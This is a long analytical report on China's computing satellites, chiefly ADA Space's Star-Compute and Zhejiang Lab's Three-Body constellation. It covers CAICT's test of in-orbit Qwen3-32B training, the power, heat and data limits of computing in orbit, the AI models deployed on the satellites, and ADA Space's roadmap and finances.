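The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to ADA Space's announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, carried by 智通财经, CAICT confirmed the Libra's nominal speed and found that the satellite had completed training and inference with Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with about 32 billion parameters. CAICT also found that the cooling loop and radiators were working normally and could support a 10-kilowatt computer running continuously.

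One satellite trained a model for 45 minutes and 33 seconds within a single orbit. It updated all of the model's parameters, and the loss, which measures the model's error, fell steadily. ADA Space compared this with the longest single run on Google's prototype in orbit, which lasted about 15 minutes. The company's English press release, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), called the satellite's run a world record.

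The announcement names Qwen3-32B under one finding and gives the duration of the long run under another, without stating that the long run used that model. Deng and Li write only that the satellite trained "an artificial intelligence model" for 45 minutes. The natural reading is that both findings describe the same run, but the satellite could have trained Qwen3-32B briefly and a smaller model for longer, which would be much easier.

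ADA Space did not explain how CAICT made its measurements. Anyone testing a satellite in orbit has to rely on data that the satellite sends down. CAICT may have chosen the training text itself, repeated the same steps on a computer on the ground and compared the losses. If they matched, that would be strong evidence that the satellite did the calculation. CAICT may instead have reviewed ADA Space's logs, which would be much weaker evidence.

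CAICT is independent of ADA Space but has an interest in the industry. In April 2026, it co-hosted a conference on space computing at which ADA Space announced that an earlier system had passed all 19 of CAICT's tests. Even so, CAICT's verdict in November was more cautious than the company's. According to ACN Newswire, it concluded that the technical approach was "initially feasible" and could provide engineering data for further development.

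The published results don't include temperature, power readings or sustained speed. Jiemian News welcomed the tests in *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) as a guide to the gap between computing power "on paper" and what is usable in orbit. To show how much of the nominal 32 PFLOPS is usable, CAICT would have to publish how much text the satellite processed during the 45 minutes.

### What happens in a training step

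A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model calculates its predictions for a batch of text. A formula then compares these predictions with the actual text to calculate the loss. Backpropagation works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which is how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Finally, the program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

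Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, which it multiplies by its input, and *w* is 1. For an input of 2, it predicts 2. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 1. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2, or −4, so raising *w* would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises *w* by 0.2 to 1.2. The model now predicts 2.4, and the squared error falls to 0.36. Training Qwen3-32B repeats this process thousands of times, adjusting 32 billion parameters at once.

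Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of specialised text. Developers often use a light version that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set, perhaps one percent as many. Jiemian News reported that AI work in orbit had mostly been inference and light fine-tuning, and that the industry considered it hard to train all the parameters of a medium-sized or larger model continuously.

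Much of the difficulty is memory. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and four for each of two running averages that steady the updates. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs 512 gigabytes, plus memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass. Light fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains a set of added parameters one percent its size, needs about 69 gigabytes, mostly to hold the frozen model.

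An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one could barely hold a lightly fine-tuned model, while full training would take at least seven. Those chips have to exchange data at every step, and a fault in any one can stop the run. Training also keeps them all busy continuously, whereas a satellite that handles occasional queries can cool down between them.

If the Libra did train all of Qwen3-32B by the usual method, it must carry several large chips that work together as one machine. That is more informative than the length of the run, because earlier tests in orbit did not need chips to work together in this way.

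ADA Space most likely did its "full-parameter" training on the finished model that Alibaba has published, not from scratch, since a model that started with random parameters would hardly be called Qwen3-32B. Changing all the parameters of a finished model is full-parameter fine-tuning, or continued training if the new text is general. Both take less computation than creating the model, mainly because they need far less text.

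### How much training fits into 45 minutes

At full nominal speed, the satellite would perform 32 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 2,733 seconds, or about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. With 32 billion parameters, each token takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations, so the run could have covered at most about 460 million tokens, or roughly the text of several thousand books.

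The real number was certainly lower. The best runs on the ground achieve 40 to 70 percent of nominal speed, which would give 180 to 320 million tokens. Training programs also do some steps at sixteen bits, which is about half as fast. If ADA Space's figure includes the shortcut that Nvidia's does, the total would be halved as well.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 79,000 times the upper limit for the Libra's run. With one such run on each of its roughly 15 orbits a day, always at full nominal speed, the satellite would need more than 14 years to process that much text, while ADA Space designs its satellites to last three to five years.

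Nobody has proposed training a model like Qwen3 from scratch on one satellite. A more realistic task is adapting a finished model to a special purpose, such as interpreting satellite images or reading technical reports. A few hundred million tokens is ample text for that, so one satellite might be enough. But a single server on the ground could do the same job in about the same time, so doing it in orbit would need some other justification.

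The falling loss shows that the updates were working, since faulty gradients would normally make the loss rise or show no clear trend. It does not show that the model became better at anything useful, because a model trained repeatedly on the same small set of texts can reduce its loss by memorising them. Measuring the loss on text not used in training would check for this, but ADA Space has published neither such a test nor the loss at the start and end of the run.

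Radiation also had little time to cause harm during the 45-minute run. At the error rate Google's team expects for its own chip, eight chips would have less than a one percent chance of a silent error in that time. The run therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the satellite could train reliably for months.

### Why the run ended

Neither ADA Space nor CAICT has said why the run ended after 45 minutes and 33 seconds. The altitude of the eight satellites is unknown, but Deng and Li put the planned orbits of the whole programme between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. A satellite at those heights takes 95 to 105 minutes to circle the Earth, so the run lasted a little less than half an orbit.

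Darkness alone is an unlikely explanation, because even in the worst season for eclipses, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 550 kilometres gets more than 70 minutes of unbroken sunlight per revolution.

The satellite may generate less power than its computer uses. Ten kilowatts for 45 minutes comes to about 7.6 kilowatt-hours. If the solar panels supplied half of that, the batteries could supply the rest and recharge after the computer had switched off. Such a satellite could train a model for about half of every orbit. This explanation would fit the length of the run, but it is a guess without the size of the panels and batteries.

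Heat is another possible reason the Libra's run ended, although that would be hard to reconcile with the finding that the system can cool a 10-kilowatt computer continuously. Deng and Li attribute the 15-minute limit of Google's prototype to heat but don't explain why the Libra's run ended. The smaller satellite BUPT-1 took about 40 minutes to reach its temperature limit with two accelerators running, so a 45-minute run does not by itself prove that the temperature had levelled off.

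The strength of the evidence for the cooling system depends on how much power the computer drew, which a single power reading would establish. At 10 kilowatts, the computer would have released about 27 megajoules of heat, enough to warm a 400-kilogram satellite made entirely of aluminium by about 76 degrees if none escaped. The radiators must then have carried most of that heat away, and the run would be good evidence that they work. At 2 kilowatts, the same satellite would have warmed by only 15 degrees without any radiators, so the run would be very little evidence that they work.

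The operators may also have stopped the run on purpose because they had planned a test lasting no more than one orbit, in which case the satellite could perhaps have continued for longer. A more useful test would be to save the model's state, resume on the next orbit and continue for several days. Useful training would have to work that way if the satellite cannot run its computer all the time. ADA Space has not reported trying this.

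### The tests without results

CAICT called its findings a first batch. They cover one satellite in detail and include nothing about the six Dongfang Tiansuan computers, the cameras or the laser links. Dongfang Tiansuan announced the day after the launch that its computers had reached orbit, but the announcement does not show that they have run a model there.

The most important missing results concern the laser network that ADA Space plans to use to connect Groups 01, 02 and 03. CAICT's first results do not show whether any two Group 02 satellites have exchanged data by laser, or at what speed. Until the satellites exchange data this way, the 50 POPS is the combined capacity of separate computers, and no single job can use all of it.

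Training one model across several satellites would be harder still, because the satellites would have to combine their gradients after each step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the gradients would take up 64 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. A laser link as fast as Starlink's, 200 gigabits per second, would take about 2.6 seconds to send them. The Libra, at its full nominal speed, would take about six seconds to process a batch of a million tokens. Exchanging gradients would therefore take up a considerable part of each step, unless the satellites could compute and send data at the same time.

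Group 02 is also poorly suited to such a test. The six Dongfang Tiansuan computers together would add less than 40 percent to the Libra's speed, and each is probably too small to hold the full training state of a 32-billion-parameter model. A joint run with a smaller model could still test the laser links and the software. ADA Space would need several Libra-sized satellites to train models larger than one Libra can handle.

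## The twelve satellites of May 2025

A Long March 2D rocket carried the first twelve Star-Compute satellites into orbit from Jiuquan at 12:12 pm on 14 May 2025. ADA Space numbers them Star Era-27 to Star Era-38. They share one orbital plane at an altitude of about 500 kilometres, according to China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026). They have been in orbit for about eighteen months, so they offer more evidence than Group 02 does about what computing satellites are useful for.

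ADA Space's partner was Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou backed by the Zhejiang provincial government. CGTN (2025) reported that ADA Space developed the satellite platform, while Zhejiang Lab provided the computers and the modules for communication between satellites. However, ADA Space's draft prospectus, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange operator HKEX, lists a computer of the same speed among the company's own products, which makes it less clear who should be credited for the computers.

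### Computers, lasers and instruments

The fastest computer in the group has a nominal speed of 744 trillion operations per second (0.744 POPS), and the twelve together reach 5 POPS. Some English reports, including Yicai's *China Launches Satellite Group to Boost Space Computing Power, Xinhua Reports*, gave the 744 trillion figure for every satellite. Twelve computers at that speed would reach 8.9 POPS, so some must be slower.

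何 and 盛 (2025) report in Zhejiang Daily that a single satellite can perform at most 744 trillion operations per second, and they mention two satellite designs. ADA Space's previous generation of computers ran at 248 trillion. Four satellites at the higher speed and eight at the lower would total 4.96 POPS, which fits the published total, but neither partner has given a breakdown.

The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2025) equates 744 trillion operations per second with 21 of Apple's A17 Pro phone chips. By that measure, the whole group is about as fast as 140 phones. CGTN compared the group to some of the world's top supercomputers, "depending on the type of calculations". The type matters because the main supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is much more demanding than arithmetic on the shorter numbers used for inference. If the 5 POPS are eight-bit operations,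 two or three Nvidia H100 chips would match them.

The laser links carry up to 100 gigabits per second, half the speed of Starlink's. The engineers dropped an earlier plan that put speed first because they also had to consider reliability, cost and the schedule. They chose to test several speeds and types of link, so some links may be much slower than the maximum. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellite launches, told Business Today (2025) that the launch was "the first substantial flight test of the networking part of this concept".

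Nine months after the launch, the team had linked six of the twelve satellites, according to Science and Technology Daily's *三体计算星座实现星间组网突破 十个AI模型完成在轨验证* (2026). Zhejiang Lab also gave every instrument and ground station an internet-style address, so that a computer on the ground can contact an instrument in orbit much as it would a website. 何 and 盛 write that the engineers had to test 30 ways of connecting the satellites to two ground stations before this could work.

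The twelve satellites share 30 terabytes of storage. They photograph the ground, and two also carry cosmic X-ray detectors built by Guangxi University and China's National Astronomical Observatories.

It is unclear who owns the satellites. Zhejiang Lab says it neither makes nor owns any, according to Zhejiang Online's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026). ADA Space says in its prospectus that it had data-sharing agreements with customers for ten of the twelve, which suggests unnamed customers bought those ten. The agreements lapsed in February 2026, when ADA Space gave up its surveying and mapping licence. Customers now have to hire a licensed company to receive and decode their images.

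### One set of satellites, two programmes

Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, announced the Three-Body Computing Constellation in November 2024 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The name refers to the problem of predicting how three bodies move under one another's gravity, for which there is no general formula. Zhejiang Lab uses the name as a metaphor for many organisations working together.

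The twelve satellites were the first for both the Three-Body constellation and ADA Space's Star-Compute. unwire.hk explained this at the time, but many later reports treated the two programmes as one. China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* says Three-Body will have 2,800 satellites, which is the number ADA Space plans for Star-Compute. Zhang, in *Are Orbiting AI Data Centers China's Next Commercial Space Opportunity?*, describes Star-Compute as an expansion of Three-Body.

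The distinction matters more now because each programme has added its own satellites. Two satellites built by other companies and universities joined Three-Body on 24 July 2026. One carries a Chinese graphics processor and the other weather models. ADA Space's launch in October added eight to Star-Compute.

| | Star-Compute | Three-Body Computing Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | ADA Space | Zhejiang Lab |
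| Launched in May 2025 | 12 | The same 12 |
| Added in 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| Total launched | 20 | 14 |
| Planned size | 2,800 | About 1,000 |

Adding the two totals would give 34 satellites, but the programmes have launched only 22 between them.

Zhejiang Lab plans to have about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032, according to China Daily's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). To reach 100 by the end of 2027, its partners would have to launch 86 more in little over a year. The twelve launched in 2025 were designed to last three to five years, so they will also need replacing between 2028 and 2030, before the network is complete.

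The finished network is supposed to reach 1,000 POPS, or one quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. The Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) gives 100 quintillion, probably because of a mistranslation. The original Chinese figure uses the unit 百亿亿, which begins with the character for "hundred" but means 10¹⁸.

Together, the thousand planned satellites would have about the same nominal speed as two of van Berkel's modern racks on the ground. Thirty-one satellites like the Libra 32P would also match them, if the two programmes count operations in a similar way. 何 and 盛 therefore overstate the plan when they liken it to packing a city's computing infrastructure into a thousand satellites.

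Coverage is a better reason than speed for launching a thousand satellites. Li Chao, the project's chief engineer, estimates that one of them would pass over any point on Earth about every three minutes.

### The data that never reaches the ground

Wang told China Daily that satellites discard nearly 90 percent of their data before it reaches the ground, because they can process so little of it on board. Unwire.hk quotes Wang's example of China's solar observation satellites, which each collect about 500 gigabytes a day but can send down only 20. A computer on board could examine all 500 gigabytes and choose which 20 to send.

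The 90 percent figure is an estimate, and neither Wang nor Li cited a measurement for it. Zhejiang Lab has also described it differently. Li told China Daily that less than 10 percent of satellite data "can be effectively used", but the unused data may include data that reached the ground and was ignored.

The figure is also a poor measure of how much useful imagery is lost. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so many of the discarded photographs would have been useless for studying the ground. There is still a bottleneck, however, and a satellite executive told 杨 that more than 90 percent of remote-sensing images cannot reach users promptly after a satellite takes them.

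Wang is less definite about what the network will be used for. He told China Youth Daily (*科学发现的“摘星时代”正在到来*, 2026) that there is no hurry to answer that question, because nobody foresaw washing machines and refrigerators when electricity was new. That argument is reasonable for a research project but weaker for launching a thousand satellites, which wear out within a few years whether or not anyone has found a use for them.

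### Detecting a fire, on the ground and in orbit

When a satellite photographs a forest fire, it usually stores the image until it passes over a ground station. With four to eight contacts a day, the gap between them averages three to six hours. The station forwards the image to a processing center, where computers decode it, correct distortions and match it to a map. An analyst or an AI model then looks for fire, and someone sends the result to the firefighters.

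Li says processing takes hours or even days. Science and Technology Daily's *AI上天，卫星数据“地算”变“天算”* (2026) describes the same route for a wildfire image and says it often takes days. *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, from UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme for using space data in disasters, also attributes delays in emergency response to the transmission of raw images.

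The satellite runs the model in orbit, minutes or even seconds after taking the picture. If the model finds a fire, the satellite sends down only an alert and the coordinates. Even over BUPT-2's slow link, at 200 kilobits per second, a one-kilobyte message would take 0.04 seconds to send. ADA Space's executive vice-president, Zhao Hongjie, said at the launch that the satellites would make it possible to monitor forest fires worldwide within seconds.

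The twelve satellites cannot provide fast fire warnings because they share one orbital plane, and the Earth's rotation carries any given place beneath that plane only about twice a day. A fire that starts just after the satellites have passed could burn for half a day before one of them sees it. The alert then has to wait until that satellite comes within view of a ground station, unless laser links can pass it to a satellite that already has one in view. Onboard processing removes the delay for downloading and analysing the image, but a fast warning also needs many more satellites and a working network.

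The constellation has found at least one real fire, in northwest China on 12 November 2025. During routine imaging, a model that looks for anomalies on the Earth's surface detected the fire, classified it as probable straw burning and marked the extent of the flames and smoke. Zhejiang Lab has not said how long this took, when the result reached the ground or whether anyone acted on it.

The detection therefore shows that the method is feasible, but not that it is faster than existing services, the best of which take much less than "days". NASA's fire-mapping service processes its satellite data on the ground and publishes detections within about three hours for most of the world. Its sensors capture less detail than a high-resolution camera, but a new system would have to beat three hours to be useful for early warning.

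### Twenty AI models in orbit

Zhejiang Lab had put ten AI models on the satellites by February 2026 and twenty by July. The two largest in February each had 8 billion parameters, one for images of the Earth and one for astronomy. The lab uploaded six of the ten by radio after the launch. Among those whose size Science and Technology Daily reported, the largest had 600 million parameters. The satellites already carried an 8-billion-parameter model at launch. At eight bits per parameter, a model that large takes up at least 8 gigabytes, which is a lot to send to a satellite that is in contact for less than ten minutes at a time.

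On 10 November 2025, the team tested the Earth-imaging model on 189 square kilometres of a city in northwest China, where it identified bridges and sports grounds under heavy snow. (Science and Technology Daily dates this to 2024, before the satellites were in orbit.) Recognising objects under snow is a good test of a model, but a computer on the ground could have done the survey just as well a day later, since bridges and sports grounds don't move. The test therefore showed only that a model of this size works in orbit.

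The test of 6 February 2026 also used the network between satellites, with three of them working together to find frozen bodies of water. They took the images, did some of the processing, passed data between them, ran a model that identifies features of the land surface, and sent down the result. Zhejiang Lab has not said how much data they exchanged or how long it took. Finding frozen lakes is no more urgent than finding bridges, so this too was a feasibility test. It was still valuable, because an imaging satellite without a powerful computer would need the same sequence of steps to use another satellite's.

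There is a stronger case for running the astronomy model in orbit. The model looks for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from events such as the collapse of a massive star. The afterglow fades quickly, so astronomers need to know about a burst at once to point other telescopes at it. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model cut processing time from hours to seconds and identified events with 99 percent accuracy. It also reduced the data sent down from several hundred megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes.

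The time saved matters more here than the data saved, because an ordinary downlink could carry a few hundred megabytes in a single contact. A computer on the ground would need a continuous connection to the satellite to respond as quickly. However, NASA's Swift telescope has detected bursts on board and sent their positions to the ground within seconds since 2004, with far less computing power. To justify its larger computer, the new model would have to classify bursts better than simpler software like Swift's, and Zhejiang Lab has not published a comparison.

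One of the two satellites added in July 2026 can use AI to manage its own tasks. If clouds cover its target, the model cancels the task and schedules another attempt, Zhejiang Online reported. Previously, operators found out about the clouds only after the image reached the ground. This is a clear advantage of computing in orbit, although it probably needs only a small model and modest computing power.

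The benefit of the other satellite, which carries weather models, is less certain. Its developers say one of the models can cut forecasting time from hours to minutes. Wang Zhi, who leads the constellation's technical team, said that in theory the satellite could send down a new forecast each time it passes over China. But a forecast normally starts from a picture of the whole atmosphere, which weather centers assemble from satellites, balloons and ground stations. A single satellite observes only the strip beneath it, so its forecasts may be faster but less accurate.

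### Sending Qwen3 to the satellites

In November 2025, ADA Space sent Alibaba's language model Qwen3 to the satellites by radio. Operators on the ground then sent up questions, and a satellite ran the model and sent back the answers. *Chinese aerospace firm unveils massive space computing plan* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the whole cycle took less than two minutes. ADA Space announced the trial about two months later, at a seminar organised by CAICT.

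ADA Space's executive vice-president Wang Yabo called it the world's first deployment of a general-purpose large model "from ground control to an operational satellite constellation in orbit", China Daily's *Chengdu firm sets up large computing model in space* (2026) reported. ADA Space had already flown satellites with large AI models in September 2024, so the new part was sending a general-purpose model to satellites already in orbit.

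The model was probably very small. ADA Space did not say which size of Qwen3 it used, and they range from 0.6 billion parameters to well over 32 billion. But Science and Technology Daily lists a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters among those sent up from the ground, and this is most likely the same one. It could run on a phone, and would have about a fiftieth as many parameters as the Qwen3-32B that CAICT tested on the Libra a year later.

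A small model would also have been much easier to send. At BUPT-2's uplink speed, sending the model's 0.6 gigabytes would take about 6.7 hours, or 40 ten-minute contacts. Qwen3-32B would need more than 2,000 contacts, which would take over a year at five a day. ADA Space has not published its uplink speed, which may be much faster.

The trial showed that the operators could add a language model to a satellite after launch and get answers from it. This is useful because a satellite lasts for years, while AI models improve every few months. The trial did not show any advantage over a computer on the ground, which would have answered within seconds, without waiting for a satellite to come into view. The questions came from Earth and the answers returned to Earth, which Turyshev considers the hardest case to justify.

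### Controlling a robot from orbit

In a later trial, a laboratory run jointly by ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used a language model in orbit to direct a humanoid robot on the ground. An operator spoke a command, and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate other software and devices, sent it to the satellites. The model processed the command and returned its decision to OpenClaw, which then directed the robot, according to a March report by the World Internet Conference (2026).

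ADA Space announced on 3 April that the control system had passed all 19 of CAICT's tests. According to 凤凰网科技, the tests covered every stage from the spoken command to the robot's report of what it had done. Neither ADA Space nor CAICT has published the individual tests, the pass marks or the delay between command and movement, so the perfect score is hard to interpret.

The delay would limit what such a system could do. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, but the Qwen3 trial took up to two minutes per answer. So the satellite almost certainly selected only the general action, such as walking forward, while the robot's own computer controlled its legs. Twelve satellites in one plane also could not stay in contact with a robot all day.

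The World Internet Conference suggests using satellites in this way for robots, drones and vehicles where ground networks are unreliable. In Zhang's article, Li Ye, who heads a Shanghai industry association, makes a similar case for deserts, oceans and disaster areas. Such places do need computing, but a machine that can reach a computing satellite could also use a communications satellite to reach a data center on the ground, with far larger models. A model small enough for one of these twelve satellites could probably also run on the robot itself, which would then need no connection. The trial therefore showed only that remote control through a model in orbit is feasible.

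## ADA Space's plan for 2,800 satellites and its finances

ADA Space intends Star-Compute mainly for machines like the robot in that trial. In January 2026 it said the network would serve self-driving vehicles, drones and robots on land, at sea and in the air, China Daily reported. The company expects to serve hundreds of millions of these machines, which it calls "silicon-based agents". Of the 2,800 satellites, 2,400 would run finished AI models and 400 would train models.

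### The roadmap to 2035

ADA Space plans to have about 1,000 satellites in commercial service before 2030 and all 2,800 in orbit before 2035, 温 reported on the night of the October launch. More than 95 percent of the first thousand would be inference satellites, and by the same date the company wants to have tested a very large training satellite in orbit. The finished network would also connect to more than 100 ground data centers, according to Xinhua's *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push* (2026).

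Only some of the satellites would fly in dawn-dusk orbits, which get near-constant sunlight. Science and Technology Daily reports that others would fly in different sun-synchronous orbits or in low-inclination orbits, which stay closer to the equator. Many of those satellites would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, so they would need larger batteries or have to stop computing while in shadow.

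The company says the full fleet would provide on the order of 100,000 P for inference and 1,000,000 P for training, where one P is a thousand trillion operations per second. It does not give the numerical precision of these operations. The training satellites would make up a seventh of the fleet but about 91 percent of its computing power, and nearly all of them would be launched after 2030. At the planned average computing power per satellite, 950 inference satellites would provide about 40,000 P, less than 4 percent of the final total.

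The total inference capacity is small for the 100 million machines it is meant to serve. Divided equally, 100,000 P gives each machine one trillion operations per second, about a thirty-fifth of the speed of the A17 Pro phone chip. The machines would not all need the network at once, so each could use much more for short periods. Even so, the network could at most help with occasional difficult tasks, and the machines would need their own computers for everything else.

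### The computing power each satellite would need

The inference target works out to about 42 P per satellite, 1.3 times the nominal speed of the Libra 32P. At the efficiency of van Berkel's modern rack on the ground, a 42-P computer would draw about 10 kilowatts, which is what ADA Space designed the Libra's cooling system to handle. The company would therefore have to build 2,400 close copies of the Libra, with slightly faster chips. It would also have to keep the computers running for years, and the longest run it has reported lasted 45 minutes.

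The training target is far more demanding. To reach one million P with 400 satellites, each would have to supply 2,500 P, about 78 times the Libra's speed. That equals five of van Berkel's racks, which together draw 600 kilowatts. By Turyshev's figures, a satellite with that much computing power would need about 3,400 square metres of solar panel, as much as 34 current Starlink satellites have, and at least 725 square metres of radiator at room temperature.

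Better chips could make the satellites much smaller. If the power needed for each operation halved every two years until 2034, a 2,500-P computer would draw about 38 kilowatts. Its satellite would need about 210 square metres of solar panel and 45 square metres of radiator, which is large but plausible. The training target depends mostly on chips that do not exist yet, and on whether ADA Space can buy them under American export controls. The company could also report a figure closer to the target by counting four-bit operations instead of eight-bit ones, because chips designed for four-bit operations typically perform them about twice as fast.

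All 2,800 satellites together would have about as much computing power as 2,200 of today's racks, which draw 264 megawatts. So if ADA Space met every target, its network in 2035 would have roughly a quarter of the computing power of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with today's equipment.

### How many satellites a year

ADA Space's production plans fall far short of its roadmap. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Space Ventures Accelerate Global Expansion with Record Satellite Export* (2026) puts output at 24 satellites in 2026, rising to 60 a year by 2028. A company profile by 凤凰网科技 lists 16 more satellites in the rest of 2026, 36 in 2027 and 60 in 2028. The two accounts are consistent if the 24 include the eight launched in October.

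| | Satellites per year |
|---|---|
| Output in 2026 | 24 |
| Planned output in 2027 | 36 |
| Planned output in 2028 | 60 |
| Needed to have 1,000 in orbit by the end of 2029 | about 320 |
| Needed in 2030–2034 for a full network, if satellites last five years | 560 |
| Needed in 2032–2034 for a full network, if satellites last three years | about 930 |

The figures in the last two rows are so high because the satellites wear out. If they last five years, none of those launched before 2030 will still be working at the end of 2034, so ADA Space will have to build all 2,800 from 2030 through 2034. It would then have to keep building 560 a year to maintain the network.

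In its prospectus, published on 5 November 2026 to sell shares, the company set a nearer and smaller target of launching the first 100 Star-Compute satellites by 2028, 东方财富网 reported. Twenty are already in orbit. If every satellite on the production schedule joined the programme, the total would reach 72 at the end of 2027 and 132 at the end of 2028. The company could therefore reach its target during 2028 if most of these satellites count towards Star-Compute and rockets are available.

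The two targets are hard to reconcile. Even with 132 satellites at the end of 2028, ADA Space would have to add 868 in 2029 to reach a thousand before 2030, more than fourteen times its planned output for 2028. The prospectus target of 100 is the better guide to what the company expects to do, because ADA Space can be held legally responsible for misleading statements in a prospectus. The company has told investors that the network can grow without relying on "a fixed deployment scale", which leaves it free to stop well short of 2,800.

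More factory space could close part of the gap. ADA Space's 3D-printing plant in Chongzhou, near Chengdu, can make about 200 sets of structural parts a year, so the supply of these parts is not what limits output to 60 satellites. ChinaTechNews reports that standard designs have cut design time to three weeks and assembly time to four months per satellite. At that pace, building 320 satellites a year would require assembling more than 100 at once.

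The programme also needs permission from regulators. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits between countries, has given ADA Space approval for 3,157 satellites, including the 2,800. This gives the company a claim to the frequencies but does not authorise it to build the satellites. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved 60 in February 2025. ADA Space needs further approvals to complete even the first hundred.

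### From city models to satellites

Lu Chuan founded ADA Space in Chengdu in May 2018, while working on AI, spaceflight and communications at the city's University of Electronic Science and Technology. Lu worked at the university from 2006 to 2021. The company launched its first satellite with onboard AI in December 2018. It has launched 35 satellites in 15 missions, and 凤凰网科技 counts 29 of them as AI satellites.

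ADA Space earned very little from satellites in its first five years. Its main product was software that turns satellite photographs into three-dimensional models of cities, which it sold to local governments and tourism projects. These and similar services brought in 91 percent of its revenue in 2023, while satellites brought in less than one percent. 凤凰网科技 describes the company in those years as essentially a maker of computer renderings from space. ADA Space began developing computing satellites in 2023 and in September 2024 launched one that could run a large AI model.

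ADA Space now designs and assembles satellites in Chengdu and Taizhou and tests them in Jiaxing, and it is building a larger center in Shenzhen for 543 million yuan. Its shareholders include state-owned funds from Chengdu, Taizhou and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. 凤凰网科技 points out that local governments usually expect factories and output in return for such investments, so the company may not have chosen its sites only for efficiency. The prospectus cites the cost of running the Taizhou center as one reason for a larger loss in 2026.

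### What customers buy today

Satellites became ADA Space's largest source of revenue for the first time in the first half of 2026. The company's losses have grown every year since 2023:

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Share of revenue from satellites and related services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 508 | 139 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 553 | 177 | 16.4% |
| 2025 | 703 | 256 | 36.5% |
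| First half of 2026 | 226 | 151 | 57.7% |

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 6.3 percent lower than a year earlier. This does not necessarily mean that demand is weaker. Under some contracts, part of the revenue counts only after the satellite has launched, passed its tests and been handed over, according to TechNode's *Adaspace Put AI on Satellites. Now It Wants to Sell Computing Time* (2026). A late launch can therefore push revenue into the next year even when the satellite is finished.

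The losses look less severe because about 71 million yuan of the 151 million was the cost of shares awarded to staff, which uses no cash. The company also spent 109 million yuan on research and development, nearly half of its revenue. After direct costs, it kept 53.3 percent of the price of its satellites as gross margin in the first half of 2026, and its operations brought in more cash than they used, according to 金融界's *国星宇航通过港交所上市聆讯，114颗AI卫星订单合约总值34.75亿元* (2026).

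A bigger problem is that ADA Space takes an average of 611 days to collect what customers owe it. At the end of June, 305 million yuan of its bills had gone unpaid for more than a year, and state-owned customers or projects led by them accounted for 73 percent of the total owed. 凤凰网科技 compares the company to a building contractor that pays for the work first and then waits for the client to pay.

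The company also depends on a few customers. The five largest provided 91 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 78 percent in 2025. Only 7.1 percent of its satellite customers returned. This is less alarming than it would be for a subscription, because satellites last for years, but ADA Space still has to find new buyers almost every year.

### Income from computing time

Renting out computers in orbit would give ADA Space steadier income than selling satellites. A customer would send a program to a satellite and pay by the job or by the month, as with cloud computing on the ground. In one demonstration, according to TechNode, a subsidiary of the Chinese transport technology company PCI ran its traffic-analysis model on an ADA Space satellite. TechNode does not report a price, and describes selling computing time as a business that ADA Space hopes to develop.

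The reported accounts do not list income from computing time separately. Sales of AI computing satellites brought in 125 million of the 131 million yuan from satellites and related services in the first half of 2026, leaving about 6 million for everything else in the category, including satellite operation and parts. Some computing income could also appear under the other main category, services based on satellite data, but TechNode's example from that category is a system that makes landscapes for games and films.

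凤凰网科技 reports that processing images in orbit already earns money, that computing for other companies' satellites has barely started, and that data centers in space are a distant prospect. Nobody yet knows how many satellite owners need to borrow computing power, or whether they would keep paying for it. ADA Space signed cooperation agreements with Tencent Cloud in June 2026 and with the AI company SenseTime in July. The agreements may bring in users, but the only firm order reported from either company was SenseTime's for two satellites.

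### The 114 satellites on order

On 20 October 2026, ADA Space had orders for 114 AI satellites worth 3.475 billion yuan, nearly five times its 2025 revenue. The average price was about 30 million yuan per satellite. In early May, according to Finet, it had orders for 37 satellites worth 1.231 billion yuan, or about 33 million each.

The order book therefore tripled in less than six months, just before the company sold shares. 凤凰网科技 cautions that the newer orders have not yet been delivered or paid for. On the current production schedule, ADA Space could complete them around the end of 2028 at the earliest. That would bring in about 1.6 billion yuan a year, more than twice its total revenue in 2025, if customers accept the satellites and pay on time.

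Most of the ordered satellites probably count towards Star-Compute, although ADA Space has not said how many do. The company plans to build 112 satellites between October 2026 and the end of 2028, nearly the number on order. It also needs 80 more in that period to reach Star-Compute's first 100. If those 80 were separate from the ordered satellites, it would have to build 194. ADA Space already counts all twelve satellites in Group 01 towards the programme, although customers appear to have bought ten of them.

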